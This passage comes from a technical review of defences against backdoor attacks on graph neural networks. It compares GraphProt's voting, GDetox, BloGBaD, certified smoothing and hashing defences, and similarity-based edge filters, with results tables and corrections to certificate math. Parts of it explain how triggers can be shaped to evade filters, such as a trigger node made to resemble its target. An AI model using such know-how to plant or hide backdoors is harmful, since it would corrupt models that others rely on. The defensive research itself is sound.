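### Results on backdoored models

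GraphProt's developers tested it on three common types of GNN (GCN, SAGE and GAT), which combine neighbours' features in different ways. They used five graph-classification datasets of molecules or proteins (AIDS, ENZYMES, DHFR, NCI1 and PROTEINS) and one of researchers' collaboration networks (COLLAB). They used two-thirds of each dataset to train the backdoored model and the rest for testing.

The attackers had full control of training. All three types of GNN were tested against GTA, which generates a separate trigger for each graph. The GCN was also tested against SBA, which uses a random subgraph as its trigger, and Motif, which designs its trigger from statistics on small patterns of connections in the data. Triggers had five nodes. The defender used K = 5, p = 0.2 and r = 0.8, so each answer required only five queries.

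The rows below are representative. The figures in brackets are the percentage points of accuracy the defended model lost compared with a model that never had a backdoor.

| Attack, GNN and dataset | ASR with no defence (%) | Clean model's ASR (%) | Random sampling | Topology sampling | Topology-feature sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA, GCN, AIDS | 99.8 | 16.5 | 19.5 (4.1) | 14.2 (1.9) | 5.8 (4.9) |
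| GTA, GCN, PROTEINS | 74.4 | 21.4 | 18.5 (5.2) | 11.2 (3.6) | 19.7 (4.1) |
| GTA, SAGE, COLLAB | 98.0 | 17.0 | 23.6 (2.2) | 21.4 (1.5) | 23.9 (8.8) |
| GTA, GAT, NCI1 | 98.2 | 12.8 | 16.4 (1.9) | 15.8 (2.1) | 21.9 (3.6) |
| SBA, GCN, DHFR | 79.2 | 2.5 | 23.8 (2.3) | 14.5 (1.2) | 16.9 (5.1) |
| Motif, GCN, AIDS | 96.5 | 8.7 | 21.4 (2.8) | 17.8 (1.9) | 13.2 (5.6) |

GraphProt greatly reduced the attack success rate (ASR) in every case. Averages over all the rows in the two results tables give a fuller picture:

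| Attack | ASR with no defence (%) | Clean model's ASR (%) | Random sampling | Topology sampling | Topology-feature sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA (18 combinations) | 93.9 | 16.2 | 21.4 (3.8) | 16.1 (3.5) | 16.9 (6.4) |
| SBA (6 combinations) | 72.5 | 6.1 | 20.9 (5.0) | 11.9 (3.5) | 18.8 (6.0) |
| Motif (6 combinations) | 89.8 | 8.2 | 20.2 (3.4) | 15.0 (2.7) | 18.0 (6.2) |

These averages differ from those in the text of *GraphProt*. For GTA, the text gives an average ASR of 19.7 per cent and an accuracy loss of 5.3 points over the three variants, but the rows average 18.2 per cent and 4.5 points. For SBA and Motif together, the text gives an ASR of 17.2 per cent, but the rows average 17.5 per cent, and the lower figure matches the SBA rows alone. The differences do not change the overall result, and the text's figures for GTA make the defence look slightly worse than the rows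 do.

Topology sampling had the lowest average ASR against all three attacks and reduced accuracy the least. Topology-feature sampling reduced accuracy the most, although it achieved the lowest single ASR in either table, 5.8 per cent on AIDS.

The results have no error bars, but comparing the preprint with the published paper gives a rough idea of how much they vary. With the same settings, the results for random sampling against GTA average 19.8 per cent in the preprint and 21.4 per cent in the published paper, so differences of one or two points between variants don't mean much.

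### Comparison with a clean model

GTA optimises its triggers so heavily that they partly work as ordinary adversarial inputs, which cause errors even in models without a backdoor. On AIDS, they caused errors in the clean GCN 16.5 per cent of the time.

Against GTA, GraphProt averaged 18.2 per cent, close to the clean models' 16.2 per cent. Topology sampling did better than the clean model in half of the 18 combinations. This is possible because GraphProt changes the input, which can weaken even a trigger that would have fooled a clean model.

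The results for SBA and Motif are less favourable. A clean model assigned the target label to 7.2 per cent of these triggered graphs on average, compared with 17.5 per cent for the backdoored model with GraphProt. The trigger's effect on a clean model therefore doesn't account for about ten percentage points of the remaining ASR.

The backdoor may or may not cause those ten points. Cutting a graph into small pieces makes the model less accurate, and some of its extra mistakes will assign graphs to the target class. Running GraphProt on a clean model with the same triggered graphs would separate these errors from the backdoor's effect, but the trials did not include this test.

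Overall accuracy can't settle the question either. Yang and colleagues report that the clean GCN for NCI1 classified only 67.5 per cent of ordinary graphs correctly, but assigned the target label to just 9.4 per cent of graphs with a GTA trigger. NCI1 has two classes, so most of the model's errors must have been on graphs from the target class, unless the trials left out graphs that the model already misclassified. Separate accuracy figures for each class would have made the remaining ASR easier to interpret.

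### Effects of trigger size and sampling

GraphProt's ablations all used a GCN trained on the AIDS dataset, a setting where topology-feature sampling did unusually well. Most used the GTA attack.

With triggers of 1 to 10 nodes, ASR rose with trigger size for all three variants, with a sharp increase at around eight nodes, about half the average graph. A possible reason, based on the sampling example, is that when eight of 16 nodes belong to the trigger, only half of the samples contain fewer than two trigger nodes, so the vote is no better than chance. The filter also reaches its limit at this size because it relies on the trigger being in the smaller cluster. Once the trigger makes up more than half of the graph, the filter may delete the real graph and keep the trigger. Topology-feature sampling had the smallest rise, probably because it also hides some of the trigger's features.

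Accuracy on clean graphs varied by less than three points over the same range, so a defender who monitored only that accuracy would not notice that the defence was failing.

Increasing the number of subgraphs from 1 to 22 lowered ASR to 19 per cent for random sampling, 14 per cent for topology sampling and 6 per cent for topology-feature sampling. Five subgraphs gave almost the same figures in the main trials. The remaining errors seem more likely to come from graphs in which most subgraphs consistently get the target label, whether from trigger fragments or ordinary error, than from unlucky draws. More votes should have removed many of the errors caused by unlucky draws.

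The description of this experiment also omits how the subgraph size was set. In topology sampling, K determines both the number of subgraphs and their size. For an average AIDS graph and K = 22, the formula gives subgraphs with no nodes, so the experiment must have set their size in some other way.

Taking larger samples raises both accuracy and ASR. In the 16-node example, drawing six nodes instead of three leaves only 39 per cent of samples with at most one trigger node. GraphProt uses a sampling rate of 20 per cent and keeps 80 per cent of the features because accuracy was already fairly high at these values while ASR was still low. Finding these values requires labelled clean graphs and known triggers, which GraphProt's defender doesn't have, so a customer would have to use the defaults without knowing whether they suit their own model.

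The shape of the trigger mattered less. Results were similar for SBA triggers generated by four methods, including fully connected triggers, though random sampling did somewhat worse against triggers with a few highly connected nodes.

None of the ablations switches off the filter, so the trials don't measure how much it contributes. A different filter did poorly in an earlier test by Zhang and colleagues, who developed SBA. It searched each graph for its densest subgraph and deleted the edges in it. Although the search was given the number of nodes in the trigger, it found the trigger in only 13 per cent of graphs on a Bitcoin dataset, 5 per cent on Twitter and 2 per cent on COLLAB. Accuracy fell by 11 to 17 points, while ASR fell by at most 7. GraphProt's filter uses features as well as density, but most of the method's protection may come from the vote.

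### Randomized smoothing

GraphProt's random sampling is a form of randomized smoothing, which replaces a model's answer for one input with its most common answer over many randomly altered copies. Smoothing can provide a certificate, a proof that no trigger below a certain size can change the result. In *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2020) proved the first certificate that works for any GNN against attackers who add or delete edges.

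GraphProt's trials include a defence from this line of work that adds random noise to the graph's structure. Against GTA, it left an average attack success rate of 39.8 per cent, about twice the rate with GraphProt, but lowered accuracy by only one point.

Zhang and colleagues had already tried smoothing against their own SBA attack in 2021. They treat a graph with n nodes as a list of n(n − 1)/2 node pairs, each connected or unconnected. The defender makes an altered copy of the graph by keeping a random 10 per cent of the pairs and marking the rest as unconnected. The defender then classifies 100 such copies and takes the majority label.

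Suppose the defender keeps z of the s pairs, and p is a lower bound on the probability that a random copy gets the winning label. The vote is then certain to withstand any change to R pairs if

C(s − R, z) / C(s, z) > 1.5 − p.

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the left-hand side is the probability that a random copy contains none of the changed pairs. A trigger with T nodes changes at most T(T − 1)/2 pairs.

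An average Twitter graph has 63 nodes and so 1,953 pairs, of which the defender keeps 196. Even if all 100 copies get the same label, p is less than 1, because 100 samples can't rule out rare exceptions. At the 99.9 per cent confidence that Zhang and colleagues use, p = 0.001^(1/100) ≈ 0.93, so the left-hand side must exceed about 0.57. It is about 0.59 for five changed pairs and 0.53 for six. The certificate therefore covers a trigger of three nodes, which changes up to three pairs, but not one of four nodes, which changes up to six. With unlimited samples, it would also cover a four-node trigger.

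The experiments used much bigger triggers, with 13 nodes by default. Zhang and colleagues found that every Twitter graph had a certified trigger size below 10 per cent of the average graph's size, while the default trigger was 20 per cent.

A defence can still work against triggers larger than its certificate covers. With the default trigger on Twitter, smoothing reduced ASR from 0.82 to 0.43 and lowered accuracy by 0.02. When the trigger grew to 30 per cent of the size of the average graph, smoothing reduced ASR by less than 0.01. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the defence is effective in only some cases.

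Their result also required retraining the model on subsampled graphs so that it would learn to classify them. A customer with only query access can't do this. When they applied smoothing to an ordinary backdoored model, its accuracy on Twitter was 0.43 and its ASR was 0.97, higher than with no defence. Smoothing lowered even a clean model's accuracy to 0.48, which is no better than guessing. The models evidently labelled most of the sparse copies "genuine", which was the attacker's target.

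GraphProt works without retraining, and one likely reason is that it deletes most nodes but leaves the features of the remaining ones unchanged. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a node's only feature is its number of connections. Keeping a tenth of the pairs cuts that number to about a tenth for every node, so the model receives values unlike those in its training data. If this explanation is right, GraphProt should work better where the features are informative by themselves, as an atom's type often is. A customer with some labelled examples could check this before relying on the vote by measuring how accurately the model classifies sampled pieces of clean graphs.

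### GraphProt's certificate

*GraphProt* also has certificates, but only for random sampling. Let n be the number of nodes in the graph, s the number of nodes in each sample and r the number of trigger nodes. The certificates depend on

gap = p_A − p_B − δ_A − δ_B,

where p_A is a lower bound on the probability that a random sample gets the winning label, p_B is an upper bound for the runner-up, and the δ terms are small rounding corrections.

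One theorem covers triggers that bring new nodes into the graph. The prediction can't change if

max over n_Δ ≤ n + r of [ (n_Δ/n)ˢ − 2((n_Δ − r)/n)ˢ ] + 1 − gap < 0,

where n_Δ is the number of nodes in the graph once the trigger is in it. The other theorem covers triggers that only alter existing nodes, with the condition

2((n − r)/n)ˢ > 1 − gap.

The condition for altered nodes appears to contain a mistake. A sample misses the trigger with probability q = ((n − r)/n)ˢ. In the worst case, all the other samples switch from the winner to the runner-up, which lowers the winner's share of the vote by 1 − q and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. The winner is therefore safe if gap > 2(1 − q), or equivalently 2q > 2 − gap, with a 2 where the theorem has a 1. Setting n_Δ = n in the theorem for new nodes also gives the 2.

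When the vote is unanimous, the gap is 1 and the printed condition becomes 2q > 0. That condition would certify a 16-node graph even if the attacker had altered 15 of its nodes, which can't be right.

Under the corrected condition, a unanimous vote is certified only if q exceeds 0.5. For a graph of 16 nodes and samples of three, q is (13/16)³ ≈ 0.54 when the trigger has three nodes and (12/16)³ ≈ 0.42 when it has four, so the certificate covers triggers of at most three nodes.

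Larger graphs don't help, because the samples grow with the graph. At a sampling rate of 20 per cent, q approaches e^(−0.2r), which falls below 0.5 when the trigger grows from three nodes to four. Rounding allows a fourth node in a few small graphs but never a fifth, so no certificate at this rate can cover the five-node triggers in GraphProt's main trials.

The certificate also needs many more queries than the trials used. If all five samples get the same label, the defender can be 95 per cent confident only that the label's true probability is at least 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55. The second most likely label could then have a probability as high as 0.45. That gap of 0.1 is too small to certify a 16-node graph against even one trigger node. GraphProt's certified results used 1,000 samples per graph.

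With those samples, they certified correct predictions for 36.0 per cent of clean graphs on AIDS and 24.1 per cent on NCI1. Accuracy was much higher in the main trials, where random sampling with five votes correctly classified about 88 per cent of clean AIDS graphs and 64 per cent of clean NCI1 graphs. But most of those correct predictions were not certified. *GraphProt* doesn't specify the trigger size for the certified figures, which makes them hard to interpret. By the calculation above, the trigger must have four nodes or fewer at this sampling rate.

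GraphProt also reports accuracies of 56.4 and 40.3 per cent on triggered graphs that satisfy the condition for altered nodes. If the evaluation used the condition as printed, it would have let through graphs that it shouldn't have.

Certified accuracy peaked at a sampling rate of about 20 per cent and approached zero at 60 per cent. At the 60 per cent rate, samples from a 16-node graph contain nine nodes, and the certificate can cover at most one trigger node.

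GraphProt's certificate has much the same weakness that Zhang and colleagues found in theirs. Both certificates cover triggers of about three nodes, but the attacks in both sets of trials used larger ones, so the evidence that voting works against those attacks comes from the trials rather than the certificates.

### Dividing a graph instead of sampling it

Random samples overlap, so one trigger node can influence many votes. A defender can prevent this by dividing the graph into parts that share no edges or features. *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (2024) tests this approach on models that many participants trained together without pooling their data. In the experiments, 20 per cent of the participants were malicious and put triggers into half of their training graphs.

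The defender divides the graph into 30 subgraphs using a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The hash of a node's name determines which subgraph receives its features, and the hash of both endpoints' names determines which subgraph receives an edge. Every subgraph keeps all the nodes, but each node's features are set to zero in all but the one that receives them. The model then labels each subgraph, and the defender uses the majority label.

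Changing an edge or a node's features affects only one subgraph, so it can change only one vote. If the winner has T_A votes and the runner-up T_B, the result withstands

m = ⌊(T_A − T_B − 1) / 2⌋

changes, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If the winner would also win a tie, the −1 disappears. For example, a result of 26 to 4 withstands ten changes. A fully connected trigger of four nodes changes at most six edges and four sets of features, so it can't overturn this result. This certificate is exact after 30 queries, because the division involves no random sampling and leaves no uncertainty about probabilities.

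Without a defence, the attack with four-node triggers succeeded on 78 to 99 per cent of graphs in six datasets. When the vote was applied to the graphs on which the attack had succeeded, none of them received the target label. This held for every number of subgraphs, trigger size and share of malicious participants tested.

An ASR of zero could also mean that the model gives nearly empty subgraphs a non-target label by default. As evidence that the vote preserves correct answers, the experimenters report that all the triggered graphs in four datasets got their true labels back. But those datasets have only two classes, so a graph that doesn't get the target label must get the other one. COLLAB, which has three classes, and RDT-M5K, a set of Reddit discussions with five, are better tests. The true label was restored for 96 per cent of the graphs in COLLAB and 92 per cent in RDT-M5K.

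Results on clean graphs were weaker. On the Bitcoin dataset, ordinary accuracy was about 72 per cent, but the defence certified 44 per cent of graphs against 13 changes. On PROTEINS and on MUTAG, a set of molecules, certified accuracy was well below ordinary accuracy because the model misclassified too many small subgraphs. Fine-tuning the model on subgraphs helped on these three datasets but made results worse on the other three, which have larger or denser graphs. A customer with only query access cannot fine-tune the model and would have to accept the accuracy the vote gives.

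*AGNNCert* (2025) points out that GNNCert, a certificate also based on division by hashing, doesn't cover attackers who add new nodes. A new node appears in every subgraph, so it could change every vote. In fraud detection, the certificate would cover changes to the connections among existing accounts, but not dummy accounts that a fraudster attaches to their own. GraphProt's theorem for new nodes does cover such attacks, but only for very small triggers.

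GNNCert applies only to graph classification, which *AGNNCert* lists as another of its limitations. GraphProt's trials are also limited to graph classification. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, which compares defences for node classification, leaves out graph-level methods because they deal with poisoned graphs, not individual nodes under attack. To classify a single node by vote, a defender would have to keep that node in every subgraph and vary its surroundings, which only someone who holds the network could do.

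## Comparative tests of white-box and black-box defences

Two sets of published comparisons seem to conflict on how much a defender loses by seeing only a model's outputs. *GraphProt* reports that its voting method does at least as well as several white-box defences. Sui and colleagues report that GDetox, which reads and rewrites every layer, far outperforms a defence described as "black-box" in its paper's title. The two papers use "black-box" for different kinds of access.

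### What "black-box" means for BloGBaD

*Black-Box Graph Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents BloGBaD, which it describes as black-box because the defender needs neither the model's parameters nor its training data. In the first phase, a Gaussian mixture model identifies suspicious nodes in the test data, and clustering and filtering clean up their features. In the second, the defender fine-tunes the model with a loss that penalises the suspicious features.

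BloGBaD's second phase fine-tunes the model, which changes its weights, so a customer who can only submit graphs and read the answers can't run it. A host could run it for them, since some companies fine-tune closed models on customers' data, but the host would also have to accept BloGBaD's unusual loss function. Xiao Yang, the lead author on both BloGBaD and *GraphProt*, seems to have adopted a stricter definition of "black-box", since *GraphProt* groups BloGBaD with methods that depend on details of the model. In this report's terms, BloGBaD's last step is purification, though the method doesn't need the training set.

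### Do explanation-based detectors need gradients?

Another group of defences uses an explainer to find the part of a graph that determines the prediction, on the theory that a trigger will stand out. Jiang and Li (2022), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability*, turn this into a score. The explainer splits a graph's edges into an important part and the rest. If p is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted, then

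fidelity = p(whole graph) − p(graph without the important part),

infidelity = p(whole graph) − p(important part alone),

and the explainability score is fidelity minus infidelity. The whole-graph terms cancel, which leaves p(important part alone) − p(graph without it). Suppose a triggered graph has a probability of 0.90 from the trigger alone and 0.15 without it. Its score is 0.75. A clean graph usually spreads its evidence more widely, so it might have 0.60 and 0.70, for a score of −0.10.

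The defender sets the threshold at the highest score among some clean validation graphs, and deletes the important edges from any test graph whose score reaches it. On MUTAG, a set of molecules, this reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 77 to 5 per cent when the trigger had a fifth as many nodes as the average graph. Most of the triggered graphs that the detector missed were sparse.

A customer who receives probabilities could compute this score with two queries, but only after finding the important edges. Jiang and Li find them with integrated gradients, which raises the strength of all edges together from 0 to 1 and adds up how sensitive the prediction is to each edge along the way:

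score of edge i = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (α, α, …, α) dα.

F is the model's output and xᵢ is the strength of edge i. If a model with two edges computes F = x₁ + 2x₁x₂, edge 1 scores ∫₀¹(1 + 2α)dα = 2 and edge 2 scores ∫₀¹2α dα = 1, which sum to the output of 3 when both edges are at full strength. Jiang and Li write that the algorithm considers only the model's input and output. That is true of the formula, but evaluating it requires gradients at fractional edge strengths, which GNNExplainer also uses.

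Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *E-SAGE*, use the same explainer to classify single nodes, and need no clean data. Their method deletes the highest-scoring edge around a node if its score exceeds

0.45 + 0.35 / (1 + e^(1.2(d − 3.5))),

where d is the node's number of neighbours. The threshold is about 0.78 for a node with one neighbour, 0.57 for one with four and 0.45 for one with ten, so poorly connected nodes are less likely to lose a genuine edge. After each deletion the method scores the edges again, because one trigger edge can hide the importance of another. It stops when no edge exceeds the threshold or when it has deleted a quarter of the node's edges, rounded up. E-SAGE leaves the weights alone, but it too needs gradients.

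Downer, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training*, found that the important subgraph often mixes trigger nodes with ordinary ones. They therefore combine seven measurements, including a version of the explainability score, the model's confidence in the important subgraph and how closely that subgraph's nodes are connected. Two of the seven are based on how fast GNNExplainer's loss falls during gradient descent. The method flags a graph if enough of the measurements look abnormal compared with those of clean validation graphs.

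The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of poisoned graphs that the detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. A fifth of the training graphs in these tests were poisoned, so flagging every graph would score 0.33. Against random triggers, the combined method averaged 0.81 and the explainability score alone averaged 0.54.

Downer and colleagues also tried an explainer based on the Captum library, which supplies only five of the seven measurements because it has no loss curve. The best F1 score against random triggers fell by 0.07 to 0.20, depending on the dataset. An explainer that used only queries would lose the same two measurements, so these results give a rough idea of how much its F1 score would fall. The evidence is indirect, because Captum's explanations can still use gradients.

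| Method | What it needs from the model | Other data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| BloGBaD | Weight updates | Data for fine-tuning |
| Jiang and Li's detector | Probabilities and gradients | Clean validation graphs |
| E-SAGE | Gradients | None |
| Downer and colleagues' detector | Probabilities and gradients | Poisoned training graphs, clean validation graphs |
| GraphProt | Labels | None |

Of these five defences, only GraphProt was tested in a form that needs just the model's outputs. Jiang and Li's detector would be the easiest of the others to convert, by replacing integrated gradients with a query-based explainer such as SubgraphX.

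### GDetox against four other defences

Sui and colleagues compared GDetox with BloGBaD, E-SAGE, DShield and SimGuard, which looks for triggers with a detector trained by contrastive learning. They used seven attacks on self-supervised encoders, testing three only on node classification, two only on graph classification and two on both. GDetox used its usual 5 per cent of clean data.

The table gives averages over the 20 combinations of attack and dataset for nodes and the 16 for whole graphs. Figures in brackets are the percentage points of clean accuracy lost compared with the undefended encoder.

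| Defence | Node classification, ASR (%) | Graph classification, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6 | 49.9 |
| E-SAGE | 21.2 (12.3) | 13.6 (7.1) |
| BloGBaD | 17.4 (6.2) | 13.1 (5.3) |
| SimGuard | 12.7 (5.4) | 9.6 (4.9) |
| DShield | 5.2 (2.4) | 6.3 (2.6) |
| GDetox | 1.2 (0.4) | 1.5 (0.7) |

With BloGBaD, the attack success rate was still 10 to 24 per cent on the node tasks and 8 to 18 per cent on the graph tasks. With GDetox, it stayed below 4 per cent on every task. Each result is an average of five runs, and the confidence intervals are far too narrow to explain the difference.

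Even so, BloGBaD did better than GDetox does without its hidden layers. In tests from the same paper, using the GCBA attack on the same datasets, BloGBaD left an attack success rate of 13 to 24 per cent, while the two ablated versions of GDetox left 32 to 70 per cent. The ablations therefore measure how much GDetox depends on hidden layers and don't establish how much other defences need them.

Both methods were less effective with less clean data. On Cora, against the GRBA attack, cutting the clean data from 5 to 1 per cent (about 27 nodes) raised BloGBaD's ASR from 20.7 to 52.7 per cent and GDetox's from 2.2 to 11.65 per cent. If BloGBaD's filter uses only the test graph, as GraphProt's does, this sharp rise suggests that most of BloGBaD's protection came from fine-tuning. In that case, its results are weak evidence of how well filtering would protect a hosted model.

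### Were the other defences at a disadvantage?

The four defences compared with GDetox came from supervised learning, where the defender has labels. Sui and colleagues ran them without labels to match the self-supervised setting. DShield still came second to GDetox, although the lack of labels seems to put it at a particular disadvantage. *BadGCL* (2026), a study of attacks on graph models that learn a series of tasks, treats DShield as dependent on labels because it needs information about the target label to identify poisoned nodes.

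Yuan and colleagues, who developed E-SAGE, also tested it on Cora, which gives a check on how much the setting matters. They report an ASR of 4.7 to 7.8 per cent, against 15.6 to 25.9 per cent in the GDetox comparison. The two tests used different attacks, which could explain the gap, but the loss of accuracy on clean data also differed. In Yuan and colleagues' test, E-SAGE lowered a clean model's accuracy by 5.2 points on Cora and did not lower it on PubMed. In the GDetox comparison, it lowered accuracy on PubMed by 13 to 18 points. E-SAGE's threshold formula has fixed constants that were chosen using supervised classifiers, and these may not suit self-supervised encoders.

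Sui and colleagues attribute E-SAGE's weakness partly to CGBR, an attack that changes node features, because pruning edges can't undo those changes. Yet E-SAGE reduced CGBR's ASR on Cora from 78.3 to 17.3 per cent, which is lower than the ASR that remained for three of the other four attacks. Either CGBR depends on edges more than they assume, or the pruning disturbed predictions so much that some attacks failed by accident. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because accuracy also fell sharply.

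*Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025), which introduced SimGuard, tested it against SBA, GTA and two other attacks, none of which appears in the GDetox node tests. The size of GDetox's lead over these methods is thus specific to self-supervised encoders without labels. The comparison can't measure the value of white-box access, because at least three of the four rivals also need more than the model's outputs.

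### A small learned filter

The most interesting rival defence for a customer is "lightweight self-supervised gating", which Sui and colleagues built themselves. It is the small, single-layer pruning network described earlier. They tested it only against GRBA. Clean accuracy is in brackets.

| Dataset | BloGBaD, ASR (%) | Learned filter, ASR (%) | DShield, ASR (%) | GDetox, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
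| Cora | 20.68 (74.5) | 7.42 (73.2) | 6.57 (78.5) | 2.21 (81.9) |
| Citeseer | 23.02 (67.3) | 8.11 (67.0) | 6.17 (71.9) | 2.46 (74.2) |
| PubMed | 14.72 (78.6) | 5.73 (79.3) | 4.94 (82.3) | 0.61 (83.2) |
| Flickr | 13.65 (45.8) | 6.55 (46.9) | 7.71 (48.3) | 0.76 (50.4) |

With the filter, the attack success rate was less than half that with BloGBaD and close to that with DShield. The filter's accuracy was similar to BloGBaD's. Sui and colleagues describe it as significantly lower than SimGuard's, but the gap is less than one percentage point on all four datasets.

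The paper doesn't specify what access the filter needs. The filter learns to keep representations similar before and after pruning. If these are the encoder's own embeddings, a customer could compute the loss from outputs, provided that the service accepts edited graphs and returns embeddings rather than only labels.

Training the filter is harder, because ordinary gradient descent would have to run back through the hosted encoder, which a customer can't do. The customer could instead try many random prunings, query the encoder on each one, and shift the filter towards those that changed the embedding least. This could take a great many queries, and nobody has reported whether the resulting filter would be as good as one trained by gradient descent. The customer could also train the filter with a separate encoder they own.

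The objective is also odd, because the loss discourages large changes to a graph's embedding, and removing a trigger should change the embedding a great deal. The filter presumably learns from mostly clean graphs which parts are dispensable, and happens to include triggers among them. If so, an attacker could probably design a trigger that the filter would keep.

### Why GraphProt's comparison looks so different

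*GraphProt* compares its defence with fine-pruning, randomized smoothing and GNNSecurer (its name for Downer and colleagues' detector), and calls all three white-box. That label doesn't really fit randomized smoothing, because the procedure *BadImplant* describes, adding noise and taking a vote, requires the model's weights only if the defender retrains the model on noisy graphs.

The averages below come from the rows of *GraphProt*'s results, with the loss of accuracy in brackets.

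| Rival defence | GTA, ASR (%) | SBA, ASR (%) | Motif, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNSecurer | 21.2 (5.9) | 24.3 (8.3) | 18.0 (5.8) |
| Fine-pruning | 30.1 (10.0) | 39.7 (11.9) | 39.8 (11.6) |
| Randomized smoothing | 39.8 (1.0) | 26.1 (1.3) | 31.1 (0.9) |

GraphProt's best variant left 12 to 16 per cent, better than any of these, but its random-sampling variant only roughly tied with GNNSecurer. The text of *GraphProt* also makes GNNSecurer look weaker than the rows do. It gives 24.3 per cent as the average for SBA and Motif together, but that is the figure for SBA alone. The average over both is 21.1 per cent.

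More importantly, the white-box defences tested in *GraphProt* are weak representatives of their kind. Fine-pruning is a conventional choice, which Abad and colleagues found to be the third most popular baseline in the papers they reviewed, but it has done poorly in other tests on graphs. Downer and colleagues built their detector to find poisoned graphs in a training set, and measured detection, not ASR. *GraphProt* doesn't explain how it turned those detections into corrected predictions. The comparison also leaves out GDetox, GraphNAD and GCleaner, the repairs with the best results on graphs. "Comparable to white-box defences" therefore fairly describes GraphProt's results only for the defences it tested.

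The two papers' raw results can't be compared directly, although both tested GTA on COLLAB, the set of collaboration networks. GraphProt's topology sampling cut the ASR from 94.4 to 17.4 per cent on one type of GNN in a supervised classifier, while GDetox cut it from 48.2 to 1.45 per cent in a self-supervised encoder. GDetox's starting ASR was lower because Sui and colleagues had to adapt GTA to work without labels, which made it quite a different backdoor.

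The papers may not even calculate ASR the same way. On IMDB-B, a two-class dataset of film actors' networks, the encoder repaired by GDetox mislabelled about a third of clean graphs but gave the target label to fewer than 2 per cent of triggered ones. This result has the same two possible explanations as GraphProt's results on NCI1: either almost all the mislabelled graphs belonged to the target class, or the calculation left out graphs that the model already got wrong. Neither paper gives enough detail to tell which.

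GraphNAD is a better stand-in for GDetox here. Zhang and colleagues tested it on supervised graph classifiers against the same three attacks as GraphProt, and on two of the same datasets, AIDS and PROTEINS. With a clean, labelled 3 per cent of the data, GraphNAD left an ASR below 5 per cent in every case. GraphProt's topology sampling, with no clean data, left an ASR of 10 to 20 per cent on those two datasets. This suggests that white-box access and a few dozen labelled graphs together lower ASR by a further 5 to 20 points. The estimate is rough because each team trained its own backdoored models and tested its own method.

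No published test appears to compare GraphProt and GDetox directly, and comparisons from 2026 haven't done so either. *BadGCL* tests AGNNCert, RIGBD and three other defences. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) includes DShield, RIGBD and a certified defence, and argues that defences at different stages of a model's life are complementary rather than interchangeable. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* tests its defences under one protocol but covers only node classification, which excludes GraphProt.

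### An experiment that would measure the gap

A fair test would use graph classification, the one task that both methods can handle, and would give every defence the same backdoored models. Half of these could be supervised classifiers and half self-supervised encoders with a classifier on top. GraphProt could treat either kind as a black box. GDetox would repair the encoders, and GraphNAD would repair the supervised classifiers.

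Tests should vary model access and the amount of clean data separately. GDetox uses both the model's hidden layers and 5 per cent of the data, while GraphProt uses neither, so comparing them directly would not separate the effects of the two advantages. Running GDetox with 1, 3 and 5 per cent of the data would show how quickly its lead over GraphProt shrinks as clean data is reduced. The learned filter, trained by queries alone, would provide an intermediate case, and an output-only version of Jiang and Li's detector could provide another.

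Every defence also has to be tested on a clean model with the same triggered graphs. Abad and colleagues recommend reporting what a defence does when there is no backdoor, and note that most papers don't discuss this. They also recommend testing both simple and advanced attacks, since some image defences failed against attacks that the defences' developers might have thought too simple to be worth testing. For graphs, that would mean including SBA with a fixed trigger, GTA, a feature-based attack, and attacks designed to defeat each defence. Someone other than the defences' developers should fix the settings before the final test, using attacks that don't appear in it.

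The experiment needn't be large. COLLAB has 5,000 graphs, so holding back a third for testing might leave about 1,000 triggered graphs from non-target classes. At an ASR of 15 per cent, the margin of error for one model would be about 2 points either way, small enough to detect a 10-point gap. Training several backdoored models per attack would show how much the results vary between training runs.

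The clean-model runs would also help explain the gap. Better sampling might reduce GraphProt's remaining ASR if most of it were ordinary error, but if most of it came from the backdoor, a customer who sees only the model's outputs would need a way to find the trigger before voting.

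## Attack studies that test input filters

Papers that introduce a new attack usually test it against a few defences to show that it still works against them. These defences are often filters that clean up the graph before the model receives it. Such filters need no access to the model, so a customer who sees only its outputs could use them if they can edit the graph.

### Deleting edges between dissimilar nodes

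The simplest filter compares the features of the two nodes at the ends of each edge and deletes the edge if they differ too much. It relies on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be alike. Papers mostly cite papers on related topics, for example, so a trigger node with arbitrary features stands out. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. If no entry is negative, the result lies between 0, for nodes with no features in common, and 1, for nodes with the same features in the same proportions.

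Suppose each paper in a citation network has eight features, each recording whether the paper contains a particular word. The target paper contains only the first four words, so its features are (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

| Node linked to the target | Features | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Paper on the same topic | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| Paper from another field | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.25 |
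| Trigger node with arbitrary features | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Trigger node made to resemble the target | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.75 |

A threshold of 0.1 removes the arbitrary trigger and keeps both real papers. A threshold of 0.4 also removes the paper from another field. No threshold can remove the last trigger without also removing both real papers, because the trigger resembles the target more than they do. That trigger can still activate a backdoor, such as one that responds to the eighth word.

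Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the feature vectors. If the service accepts any number as a feature value, a trigger node whose feature vector is ten times the target's has a similarity of 1 to the target and would dominate an average over the neighbours.

### How well pruning works on Cora

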